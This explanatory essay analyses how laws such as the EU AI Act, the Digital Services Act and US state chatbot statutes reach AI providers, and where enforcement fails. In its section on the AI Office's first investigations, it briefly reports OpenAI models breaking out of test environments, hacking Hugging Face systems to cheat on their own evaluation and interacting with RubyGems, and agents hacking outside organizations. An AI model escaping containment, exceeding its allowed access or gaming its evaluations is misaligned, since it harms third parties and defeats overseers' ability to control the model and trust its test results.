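When a bank uses AI to decide on loans, the AI provider can make the software wait until an employee approves each refusal. But the provider has little say over whether the bank hires enough people to read the files or lets them overrule the AI. An employee who has to approve hundreds of refusals an hour will probably approve them all. A law can require every bank to review refusals properly, whichever model it uses. Even then, Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to have strong economic incentives to hand decisions to AI in ways that violate the law's purpose or wording.

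Taxes are the clearest case of a remedy that a provider can't supply. Kulveit and colleagues want progressive taxes on AI-generated revenue to support people and to subsidize human participation in important sectors. A provider could give money to the same causes, but it could stop whenever it liked, and it can't make its competitors pay.

A provider has somewhat more control over what its own models may own or trade. For instance, it could prevent them from moving money unless a named person has authorized the transfer. But the law determines whether an AI system can hold property at all, and people who run an open-weight model could remove such a restriction.

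States run democratic processes, but software can make them easier to use. A chatbot can explain a bill in plain language, and officials can use AI to sort thousands of public comments. Kulveit and colleagues want these processes to become faster, more representative and more robust, but they don't assume more direct voter control would be enough. If AI-made content is already shifting public opinion in harmful ways, a direct democracy might turn that opinion into policy sooner.

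Providers can contribute most to making AI's work understandable. Kulveit and colleagues want people to be able to navigate law, institutions and science on their own, even when AI does much of the work. If a model drafts a tenancy agreement, the model's training affects whether the tenant can understand it. Customers may still prefer a faster system that is harder to check, so a legal requirement could be necessary here too.

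Measuring disempowerment requires both companies and governments. Proposed measures include AI's share of economic output, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and how complex legislation has become. AI providers can add evidence from their own records, as in the research on Claude conversations. But to learn how many decisions companies have handed over to AI, a government would probably have to require them to report it.

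A provider could act on the cause directly by selling tools that assist workers but not systems that replace them. This choice would have structural effects, but assisting workers is hard to separate from replacing them, because a tool that makes one accountant as productive as five lets the employer dismiss four. Employers who wanted full automation could also buy it from a competitor.

Kulveit and colleagues expect even legally binding limits on AI influence to serve mostly as "stopgaps", because such limits require people to give up some of what AI could produce. The more they give up, the more reason companies have to get around the limits. The limits also weaken if only a few countries adopt them. Those countries could fall behind economically, and the most powerful economies might then be those whose people have the least influence. International coordination would reduce that risk,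 but it would have to survive growing pressure to defect. Stopgaps could still be worth having if they give people time to develop more lasting solutions.

### Could better assistants strengthen institutions indirectly?

Even if a provider can't reform a government, its products might help citizens do so. Kulveit and colleagues suggest, among other ideas, developing AI delegates that would represent people's interests faithfully and keep pace with AI-driven competition.

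A resident deciding whether to support clearing the local forest might ignore the consultation because the documents run to hundreds of pages. An AI delegate could read the documents, ask what the resident cares about, draft a comment, find neighbors who agree and warn them before the vote. Companies already pay lawyers and lobbyists to do this kind of work. If ordinary chatbots could do it well, many more people could use legal rights that they now mostly can't exercise in practice.

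Design choices can most plausibly reduce disempowerment while people still have power that they fail to use. People can vote and strike, but often lack the time, information or organization to do so effectively, and software can help with all of these. Powerful groups also disagree among themselves, so a well-organized public may only need to tip the balance between two of them.

But a delegate also creates the kind of risk that Sharma and colleagues measured. They count handing value-laden actions to a chatbot as potential for action distortion, and a delegate exists to take such actions. If a thousand residents approve comments without reading them, the planning authority could receive a thousand comments expressing a view that few of the residents hold. A careful design would have the delegate ask about the person's values and show them each draft before sending it. Those checks take time,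 though, and people use a delegate partly to keep up with faster opponents.

The opponents would have delegates too. A property developer could pay for thousands of agents running on the strongest models, while residents relied on a free chatbot. Both sides would become more capable, but the gap could grow. A state could narrow it by funding equal access, but the result would then depend on law again.

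A delegate also can't create bargaining power that its user has lost. If an employer no longer needs someone's labor, a threat to quit won't be effective, however good the negotiator. In the forest case, the authority may ignore the residents' comments unless the law requires it to consider them. Delegates would therefore be most useful if people used them early, to secure legal duties like this one.

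## When does one jurisdiction's law change AI products everywhere?

One state's law can affect as many users as a global design choice if a provider responds by changing its product for everyone. Legal scholars were already debating in the 1990s how often this would happen online and whether it should.

### The dispute over borders

Johnson and Post argued in *Law and Borders* (1996) that computer networks were undermining law based on territory. They gave four reasons why borders make sense as limits on law offline. A state has physical power over the people and things inside its borders. Most conduct has its strongest effects nearby. The people who live under a law can help make it. And a border gives travelers notice that the rules are about to change.

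All four reasons are weaker online. A website hosted in Brazil affects Brazilians no more than one hosted in Belgium does, and someone who clicks from one to the other sees no border. Johnson and Post also argued that if Minnesota may regulate a foreign gambling site because Minnesotans can open it, then Singapore, Iraq or any other country may regulate American sites for the same reason. They hoped that governments would defer to rules that online communities made for themselves.

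In the best-known reply, *Against Cyberanarchy* (1998), Goldsmith distinguished between the scope a state gives its law and the state's ability to enforce it. Tobago could pass a law for the whole world, but it could generally enforce that law only against people who were present or had assets in Tobago, people it could extradite, and people against whom foreign courts would enforce its judgments. Most website operators therefore had little to fear from most states. A state could still reduce harm from abroad by regulating local users, internet providers and equipment. These measures could work even if some people got around them.

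Both sides discussed CompuServe, an American online service with staff and servers in Germany. In December 1995, Bavaria's justice ministry threatened to prosecute the company for carrying discussion groups that broke German pornography law. CompuServe had no way to block the groups only for Germans, so it blocked them for customers everywhere. Critics of territorial law treated this as proof that one state could regulate the world. Goldsmith pointed out that CompuServe then gave its German customers filtering software and looked for a way to block the groups in Germany alone, and that prosecutors later charged one of its executives with failing to use such technology. The German rule had spread because CompuServe couldn't divide its service by country, and Goldsmith expected such divisions to become easier.

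In a rejoinder, *Against “Against Cyberanarchy”* (2002), Post accepted that a single online sale may be no harder for the law than a sale by mail, but he objected to the scale of online activity. He imagined a map with a light for every event that affects people in Singapore. In 1450 nearly all the lights would be in or near Singapore, and even in 1950 they would cluster there. The lights for online events would be scattered across the world. Post argued that letting states regulate the local effects of foreign conduct caused little trouble while such conduct was unusual, but that once nearly everything crosses borders, everyone is subject all the time to rules they never consented to.

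For today's large AI providers, Goldsmith has the stronger argument about power, because they have offices, bank accounts and paying customers in many countries, so many states have something to seize or block. Johnson and Post's account is a much better fit for someone who anonymously publishes an altered open-weight model. But Post's concern about consent applies to large providers as well. A CompuServe customer in Canada lost access to the discussion groups because of a law that only Germans could vote on, and people in that position usually have no remedy.

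### Bradford's five conditions

The legal scholar Anu Bradford studied why companies often apply EU rules outside the EU and called the pattern the Brussels effect. For example, after the EU tightened its privacy law, many websites began asking visitors everywhere for consent to cookies. Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* (2022) describes this as the de facto form of the effect. The de jure form, in which other states copy the EU's rules, often follows because companies that already meet those rules oppose conflicting ones elsewhere.

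Bradford's explanation has five conditions, and AI satisfies some better than others. The first is a market too valuable to abandon. The EU has about 450 million consumers, and large AI providers want to sell to them. But a big market doesn't guarantee that companies will always comply. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy for about a month in 2023 after an order from the privacy regulator.

The state also needs regulatory capacity, the expertise to write workable rules and the power to punish violations. On paper the EU has both. Fines for the most serious breaches of its AI Act can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, so even a provider with modest European sales risks a large fine.

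Strictness matters because a company that meets the strictest standard has usually met the weaker ones too. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, so the EU's rules are stricter on most points. But a smaller jurisdiction can be the strictest on a single point, such as how chatbots interact with children.

Bradford's fourth condition is that the target of the rule can't easily leave. Investors can move their money to escape a tax, but a company that sells chatbots to Germans can't escape a consumer rule by moving its headquarters, because its customers are still in Germany. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) adds that customers must keep buying. If compliance made AI products much worse or more expensive, Europeans might buy fewer of them, and providers would have less reason to comply. Open-weight models make this condition harder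 to meet, since a dissatisfied customer can download a model and run it at home.

The last condition, that splitting the product costs too much, is the least certain for AI. Siegmann and Anderljung expect companies to avoid splitting when it requires "early forking", which means changing a basic feature early in development and then maintaining two versions. For a chatbot, the cost depends on which part of the system the law affects. Training and testing a second set of weights for Europe would be expensive, while changing a system prompt, filter or default by country is much cheaper. A rule that requires different training is therefore more likely to spread than one that a provider can meet by changing a setting in one country.

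Maintaining separate versions of a product also has to cost more than applying the rule everywhere. A label saying that a chatbot is an AI system costs almost nothing, so a provider may as well show it to everyone. But a provider that removes flattery could lose users. If only one state required this change, the provider might pay for a separate version there and keep the more popular one elsewhere.

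### How the AI Act reaches foreign providers

The EU also regulates some foreign companies directly, rather than relying only on voluntary imitation. The AI Act's scope clause, reproduced with its 2026 amendments in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*, covers any company that places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is. It also covers foreign providers and business users of an AI system if someone in the EU uses the system's output. Suppose a company in Texas runs AI software there to rank job applicants for an employer in Munich, and emails back only the ranking. The Act covers the company because the employer uses the ranking in Germany.

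The European Commission's 2025 guidelines explain when it considers a model to be on the EU market. They are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025), offering the model through a website, an app store or a programming interface is enough. A developer can also have duties under the Act when another company brings its model to the EU. If a Californian developer supplies a model to a Canadian company that sells a finished product in France, the developer normally counts as the model's provider. But if the developer has clearly excluded use in the EU, the Canadian company becomes the provider instead. A developer can thus use contracts, much like geoblocking, to avoid the EU's rules for its model.

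The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, so it does not restrict the automated forces that could free governments from depending on willing soldiers. It also exempts purely personal use, as well as open-source systems that don't fall under its bans, its transparency rules or its rules for high-risk uses. EU member states may pass laws that protect workers more than the Act does when employers use AI.

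Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* distinguishes a law that applies to foreign companies from one that foreign legislatures copy. A similar distinction applies to products. An American provider that changes its chatbot for users in France is only obeying a law that applies to it. The de facto Brussels effect begins when the provider makes the same change for users in Kenya, where no law requires it.

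The Act's rules for general-purpose models are the most likely to change chatbots everywhere, because they apply to the model itself. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, and it requires the provider to assess the risks and protect the model against cyberattacks. If an assessment reveals a dangerous flaw and the provider retrains the model to correct it, the provider has little reason to keep offering the flawed version elsewhere. Nagrath (2026) regards this reach as a burden and warns in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* that compliance costs and fines could discourage American investment and help China catch up.

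### Forecasts and early evidence

Siegmann and Anderljung based their forecasts on the Commission's 2021 draft of the Act. They expected some of its rules to spread beyond the EU, mainly through large American technology companies and mainly for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and medical devices. They estimated that these uses made up 5% to 15% of the EU's AI market. The Commission had estimated that the rules would add 6% to 10% to the cost of developing such systems. That increase is significant, but probably smaller than the cost of maintaining two versions of a complicated product.

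Brookings was more doubtful, because software is easier to vary than manufactured goods. It expected the Act to change connected platforms such as LinkedIn worldwide, since LinkedIn's job recommendations draw on one international network of users. But a company that builds separate hiring models for different countries could follow the EU's rules only for its European models. Elsewhere, it might keep the automatic logs, which cost little once built, and leave out the expensive human oversight.

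| Rule or use | Siegmann and Anderljung | Brookings |
|---|---|---|
| AI in medical devices | Likely to spread | Likely to spread, though foreign firms and standards bodies will help shape the rules |
| AI that manages workers | Likely for some systems | Likely on international platforms, less so for local systems |
| Credit scoring | Less likely, because markets are regional | Less likely where companies build local models |
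| Telling users that a chatbot is AI | Modest chance for AI labels | Likely on websites, less certain in phone apps |

If these forecasts are right, the rules that spread most easily will do little against disempowerment. Brookings expected the disclosure rule to change most websites but have a minor impact, which fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that flattery works even on people who know it comes from AI. Human oversight of decisions about jobs and loans could do more to preserve people's influence, but it costs money for each decision, so companies have more reason to limit it to places that require it.

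Few legislatures have copied the Act. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* found that Peru had passed laws resembling it and that Brazil and Canada were working on similar bills, while Britain, Japan, Australia and Singapore had chosen lighter approaches. South Korea borrowed the EU's language about risk but required no outside audit before launch, and set its maximum fine at about €21,000. CEPA attributes the limited copying to the Act's complexity, its high initial costs and its timing, since many governments still expected more benefit than harm from AI. It adds that a serious accident could change their minds. Privacy Laws & Business does count Chile as an imitator, so the total depends partly on how much a law must borrow from the Act to count as a copy.

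The evidence on companies appears stronger, though the Thomson Reuters Foundation called the Brussels effect it found visible but not yet broad. Its 2026 analysis covered 2,973 companies worldwide, and 47% of those citing the Act had their headquarters outside the EU. Hajdari reports in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* that American companies made up 35% of this non-EU group, the largest share of any country, and that one in five American information technology companies in the sample cited the Act.

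However, the 47% is a share of a small group. Only 13% of the companies had a formal framework for governing AI, and 53% of those frameworks cited the Act. That is about 205 companies, of which about 96, or roughly 3% of the sample, were outside the EU.

The Act covers foreign companies that sell AI in the EU, so many of the 96 foreign companies may be preparing to obey a law that applies to them, although Hajdari describes them as having no legal obligation to follow it. The companies that cite the Act also tend to have the strongest business reasons to do so, and they may have governed AI more carefully before the Act existed.

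A company that cites a law hasn't necessarily changed a product. It can mention the Act in its annual report because investors ask about it, then comply only in Europe. To find a Brussels effect, researchers would have to compare the same product inside and outside the EU, before and after the rule, and check whether the change outside had some other cause. The Foundation's data came from public information about company policies, which doesn't allow that comparison. The data do show that only 12.4% of companies had a policy requiring a person to review individual AI decisions, and Thomson Reuters reports that 72% conducted no AI impact assessments.

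*Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times, predicts that the cost of running separate systems will push companies toward the EU's standard. But it notes that American companies have responded to other EU rules by redesigning only their European services. Both responses are consistent with Bradford's theory, because the cost of running separate systems varies widely between products.

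### Grok's two restrictions

In January 2026, X, the social network that carries xAI's chatbot Grok, made one change for all users and another only in certain places. Users had been able to generate thousands of nude images of people, including minors, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, using the kind of local control over access that Goldsmith had described.

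In the middle of the month, X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing such as bikinis, for all users, including paying ones. X promised only to geoblock the generation of new images of real people in such clothing, in places where those images were illegal. A woman whose country had no such law would therefore be protected from humiliating edits of her photos but not from newly generated images of her.

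Geoblocking gave weak protection even to people whose countries had banned the images, because it blocks users based on where they are, and the person in the image may live somewhere else. Someone in a country without a ban could generate a picture of a woman in Ireland and send it to her neighbors.

Journalists also found that Grok's separate app and website could still produce images that the version on X blocked. Later in January, Reuters reporters gave Grok clothed photographs of themselves and their colleagues and said that the people shown had not consented. Grok still produced sexualized images for most of their first set of requests.

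X's worldwide restriction is hard to credit to any one law, because X acted during a public outcry in many countries, while several governments were threatening action. According to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*, the European Commission, Britain's media and privacy regulators, and Ireland's privacy regulator each opened a formal investigation into AI-generated sexualized images such as Grok's.

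EU legislators then added a specific ban to the AI Act, effective December 2 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). It forbids AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI omnibus final green light* (2026), the ban covers a provider if producing such material is the system's purpose or a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome. In the second case, a provider can avoid the ban by taking reasonable and adequate safety measures.

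The law leaves providers to decide how far those measures extend. Paul, Weiss lists several safeguards, including removing harmful material from training data and training a model to refuse. These two change the model itself, so they would probably protect people outside the EU too. Others, such as checking requests and finished images, are separate filters that a provider could switch on only for Europe. A provider that relied on those filters could comply without making its product safer elsewhere.

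The ban has had less effect so far on companies that specialize in these images. The day after it took effect, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular "nudification" websites were still accessible in the EU. One day is too short to judge a law, but these sites are hard to regulate. Unlike X, which has a large legitimate business to protect, their whole business is producing such images, so a site with no staff or assets in Europe has little reason to comply and little for a regulator to seize.

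### Chatbot rules for minors in the United States

American states can also influence products beyond their borders. Before Bradford wrote about Brussels, political scientists described a "California effect" because carmakers had adopted the state's strict emissions standards for cars sold elsewhere. California's chatbot law, SB 243, in force since January 1, 2026, applies to companies that make companion chatbots available to users in California. It defines these as chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations.

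Under SB 243, a provider must disclose that its chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could otherwise mistake it for a human, and must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. When the provider knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must also remind them at least every three hours that they should take a break and that they are not talking to a human. The provider must take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from showing minors sexually explicit images or telling them to engage in sexual conduct. People harmed by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

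California's extra protections for minors depend on the provider knowing a user's age, so a company that never learns its users' ages has fewer duties. New York's October 2026 law, S9051B, addresses this by requiring age checks. Its bans also restrict more of the conversation itself, while California's law relies more on reminders and procedures.

California and New York together have about a sixth of the US population, a much smaller market than the EU, but they have an advantage in enforcement. Several of the largest providers have their headquarters in California, where the state can reach their staff and assets directly. New York can also pursue them there. As Goldsmith explained, American states must generally enforce each other's judgments if the issuing court had jurisdiction over the defendant, whereas foreign countries often have no such duty.

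Providers could easily satisfy some of these rules everywhere. A reminder to take a break requires a timer and a sentence of text, and keeping an accurate list of the states that require it might be more trouble than showing it to every teenager. Age checks cost money, annoy adults and require the provider to handle sensitive data, so a provider has more reason to apply New York's age-check rule only in New York. The rules on flattery fall somewhere between, because a provider can easily add an instruction for one state but may need to train the model further to make it follow that instruction reliably.

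Many state laws could encourage providers to offer a single national version of a product, as long as the laws differ only in strictness, because a provider can then follow the strictest rule on each point. If the laws conflict, the provider has to split the product. For example, New York requires providers to delete the data from age checks, so if another state required them to keep it for inspectors, a provider would have to treat teenagers in the two states differently.

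OpenAI's teen version of ChatGPT shows that a provider will apply protections of this kind worldwide. But OpenAI launched it before Hochul signed New York's bill, so it is not evidence that New York's law caused the decision. Legislation may still have contributed, since California's law was already in force and other states had passed or were considering their own. The lawsuits and bad publicity OpenAI faced over teenagers' use of ChatGPT could also have led to the same decision.

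New York's law should provide better evidence after January 1, because it goes beyond what OpenAI already does. Common Sense Media found that teenagers could still turn up ChatGPT's warmth and enthusiasm, and a New York court might consider the result flattery. OpenAI could remove that setting for every teenager or only for those in New York. Researchers could find out which it does by opening teen accounts in New York and New Jersey and comparing the settings and ChatGPT's replies before and after the law takes effect.

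## What does it take to enforce an AI law, and where does enforcement fail?

New York's law will change chatbots only if providers expect the state to enforce it. Before any such rule affects a company that would rather ignore it, legislators have to draft and adopt it, officials have to explain what it requires, investigators have to gather evidence, and a regulator or judge has to reach a decision. The company can then appeal. If it loses, someone still has to collect the fine or check that the product has changed. The EU's AI Act has reached the evidence-gathering stage for the leading AI models.

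### From proposal to duty

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT was released. The draft dealt mainly with particular uses of AI, such as hiring, so legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations. They agreed on a text in December 2023. The Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, but its duties begin in stages, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains. Amendments in 2026 moved several of the start dates.

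| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | The first eight bans |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2026 | EU enforcement against those providers; chatbots must disclose that they are AI |
| December 2, 2026 | The ban on "nudification" systems |
| August 2, 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
| December 2, 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, credit and public services (originally August 2026) |
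| August 2, 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products |

A rule can apply long before anyone enforces it. The EU AI Act's first eight bans cover practices such as social scoring and harmful manipulation. Their enforcement starts in August 2026, eighteen months after they took effect, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Providers of older general-purpose models generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). By then, providers will probably have replaced many of those models.

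The Commission proposed the amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, in November 2025. They took effect on July 27, 2026, only six days before the high-risk rules were due to apply, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists unfinished technical standards as one reason the high-risk rules were delayed. Companies rely on such standards to turn a broad requirement, such as human oversight, into something an engineer can build and an inspector can check. The Commission's guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were also still a draft that summer, according to Paul, Weiss.

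The postponed rules matter for gradual disempowerment because they cover decisions that employers, banks and public authorities are handing over to AI. For some products, the delay may last longer than sixteen months. Orrick explains that systems already on the market in December 2027 will be covered only if someone substantially modifies them afterward. A company that releases a CV-sorting tool in November 2027 could therefore keep it outside the rules for years, which gives developers a reason to release early and change little. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, more than nine years after the Commission proposed the law.

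The amendments also reduced some duties. They narrowed the definition of a safety component, cut the number of AI Act obligations for machinery, and gave companies with fewer than 750 employees simpler paperwork and tailored limits on penalties. But they added the nudification ban and strengthened the EU's central enforcer.

### The AI Office

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has sole authority to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). It also oversees products that a provider builds on its own model, such as ChatGPT. National authorities oversee most other systems, which would include a bank's assistant running on OpenAI's model.

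Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three increasingly severe powers of the EU AI Office. The office can demand documents, including a provider's technical records and summaries of its training data. If these aren't enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code. When it finds a violation or a serious systemic risk, it can order the provider to reduce the risk, restrict the model in the EU, or withdraw or recall it.

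Fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would exceed €9 billion. A provider can also offer to fix a problem, and the Commission can make that promise legally binding and close the matter. This could change a product faster than a fine would, if the promise is specific enough to check.

Using these powers requires people who understand frontier models, and the office has few of them. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that it employs more than 140 people, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reports that the evaluation unit had 36 people in late July. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the two units responsible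 for compliance and for the risks of advanced models had a total of 71 people, with about 40 more posts expected during 2027.

According to Christoph, the research group Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. Recruiting them may be difficult. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found that the office had attracted some leading researchers but had not yet hired a head of safety or a lead scientific adviser. The Commission has since appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as adviser and set up a panel of 60 independent experts. The panel provides expertise but not a permanent staff of investigators.

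### The first investigations

The office soon had an incident to investigate. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a secure test environment and hacked into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on their own evaluation. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a corporate blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

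The office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after its powers took effect (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 providers received them, so the two enforcing units had little more than two staff members per provider. The requests asked how providers secure their models, allow outside testing and monitor models after release (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). Soares also reports that the Commission acknowledged OpenAI had failed to file a required report on an incident in May, when the company's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software.

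In September, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told providers to "get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). Euronews reported that by October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organizations (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026).

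Lawyers disagree about whether the Act's strongest powers cover such incidents. The Commission told Soares that providers must manage systemic risks throughout a model's life, beginning with its main training run. But Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, described the Act as product legislation, built around the moment when a company places something on the market. It is unclear how the Commission could restrict or recall an unreleased model. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin raised the practical difficulty that a provider can say it has shut the model down and now uses a different one.

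The office issued no fines in its first month of enforcement, according to Forkast. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where in the EU they had effects and what the companies had changed. Three civil society groups, joined by researchers and members of the European Parliament, urged EU leaders to move on to evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to be able to verify what providers tell it, because the most demanding duties rely on companies' own declarations.

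Four months is too short a time to call the office ineffective. The Commission fined X €120 million under another digital law in December 2025, about two years after opening its first case against the company. Companies can then challenge a fine in the EU's courts. Google lost its final appeal over its shopping search service in September 2024, seven years after the Commission fined it €2.4 billion. An AI provider may release several generations of models while a court considers a case about one of them.

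### ChatGPT and the Digital Services Act

That other law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), regulates online platforms and search engines. On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", making it the first AI chatbot in the law's strictest tier, according to The Straits Times' *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026).

The threshold for designation under the DSA is 45 million average monthly users in the EU. *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) gives a figure of 159.1 million for ChatGPT's search function. OpenAI had already reported about 120 million in the autumn of 2025, so the Commission took most of a year to act on a number far above the threshold.

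OpenAI has four months from notification, until January 2027, to meet the additional duties that the Digital Services Act (DSA) places on ChatGPT. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, it must assess and reduce systemic risks to minors, users' physical and mental well-being, fundamental rights, elections and public security. It must also submit to independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. Fines under the DSA can reach 6% of worldwide revenue, double the AI Act's limit for general-purpose models.

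These duties had not begun to apply by early December, and it is uncertain how much of ChatGPT they will cover. The designation rests on its search function, but in many conversations ChatGPT never searches the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as a related system whose risks OpenAI must assess. If the Commission agrees, it could ask OpenAI to show what its safeguards do for emotionally dependent users, and outside researchers could check the answer. If the duties cover only search, they would leave out most of the conversations in which situational disempowerment arises.

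### Fines that stay unpaid

The Commission has leverage over OpenAI because OpenAI wants to keep doing business in Europe. Clearview AI, an American company, had much less to lose there. It collected billions of photos from the internet, including photos of Europeans, to build a face-recognition service that it sells mainly to police.

Data protection authorities found that Clearview had broken EU privacy law. Italy, Greece and France each fined the company €20 million in 2022, France added €5.2 million the next year for failing to comply, and the Netherlands imposed €30.5 million in 2024. The fines total about €96 million. The authorities also ordered Clearview to stop processing people's data or to delete it.

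Clearview has no office in the EU and said it had no customers there, so the authorities had little to seize. The company called the Dutch decision unenforceable. In October 2025, the privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers, and said that EU authorities had still found no way to enforce their fines and bans. By then, the Dutch authority had begun to consider holding Clearview's directors personally liable, since they may travel to Europe even if the company's money stays in America.

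Illinois's biometric privacy law achieved more. In 2022 Clearview settled a lawsuit under that law by agreeing not to sell access to its face database to most private companies anywhere in the United States. Illinois is a single state with fewer than 13 million people, but American courts could enforce the settlement.

### Users who go around a ban

A state that can't punish a company may still be able to block its product. On March 31, 2023, Italy's data protection authority announced an order against ChatGPT, objecting that OpenAI lacked a legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models and did not check users' ages. OpenAI responded by blocking access to ChatGPT from Italy.

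*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compares the hourly output of programmers in Italy and other European countries, using more than 8,000 accounts on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. Italian output fell by about half in the first two business days after the ban and then recovered. Searches in Italy for tools to bypass the ban rose, as did the use of Tor, a network that hides where its users are.

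The increase in bypassing is easier to interpret than the fall in output. In a later version with more than 36,000 GitHub users, Kreitmeir and Raschky found that less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code after the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks, so the first estimate may exaggerate the disruption. Neither dataset shows which individuals got around the ban, and some programmers may have gone back to working without ChatGPT.

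But the order did change OpenAI's practices. ChatGPT returned to Italy on April 28, after OpenAI published more about its use of personal data, let Europeans object to its use in training, and asked Italian users to confirm their age. These changes helped people who had never tried to bypass the block. Losing most of the Italian market was reason enough for OpenAI to negotiate, so the regulator didn't have to stop every user.

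Losing access to the market for four weeks led OpenAI to change its product, but the authority had less success with punishment. In December 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month public information campaign. A court in Rome annulled the fine on appeal in March 2026, so three years of proceedings ended without a penalty.

### Political pressure

Governments can also weaken a rule before a court considers it. In February 2025, US President Donald Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital taxes, fines or regulations burden American companies. That June, he broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on large digital companies. Canada dropped the tax two days later, just before the first payments were due. A government can make the same threat over an AI law.

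It is less clear whether the EU has given way to American pressure. After the EU fined X, the US State Department denied entry to Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the DSA, and to four campaigners against online hate and disinformation. The Commission still went on to designate ChatGPT. American pressure may have contributed to the AI Act's postponement, but European companies had also lobbied for a delay, and the Commission had its own reason for one because the standards were missing.

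In the United States, the federal government has tried to limit state AI laws. A proposed ten-year ban on enforcing them failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December, Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge such laws in court and threatened some states' federal broadband funding. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but a state may hesitate to enforce one if doing so leads to a lawsuit and costs it money.

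The order named Colorado's law against discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring and lending, which the state had already postponed from February to June 2026 after businesses objected. But the order said its proposed national law should not override state protections for children. Rules for teenagers' chatbots may therefore survive political pressure more easily than rules for employers, even though the latter do more to address structural disempowerment.

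### Countries without a working regulator

Even wealthy countries have been slow to build enforcement capacity. The AI Act required each EU member state to name a single point of contact for its market regulators by August 2025. By March 2026, only 8 of the 27 had told the Commission whom they had named, according to a European Parliament briefing. These national regulators will enforce most of the Act's rules on high-risk AI. An employee in a country without a functioning authority may have the same legal rights as employees elsewhere but nobody to investigate a complaint.

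The gap is wider outside Europe. Only 6 of the 89 national AI strategies in place at the end of 2023 came from least developed countries, according to the UN trade agency's *Technology and Innovation Report 2025*. A strategy is usually only a plan, so even fewer of these countries are likely to have a binding AI law and the staff to apply it. Older laws on privacy, consumer protection or employment can fill part of the gap.

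Nigeria has shown that a poorer country can use such laws. Its consumer protection agency fined Meta $220 million in 2024 over its handling of personal data and other practices, and a tribunal upheld the fine in April 2025. But Meta warned during the dispute it might have to withdraw Facebook and Instagram from Nigeria. A country with a smaller market would find that threat harder to resist, and its people might lose a service they depend on.

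### What international agreements can enforce

A treaty could in principle help countries that can't regulate large providers alone. In September 2024, the Council of Europe, a 46-member human rights organization separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature. The treaty requires countries that ratify it to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when public authorities use AI, and to provide remedies and independent oversight.

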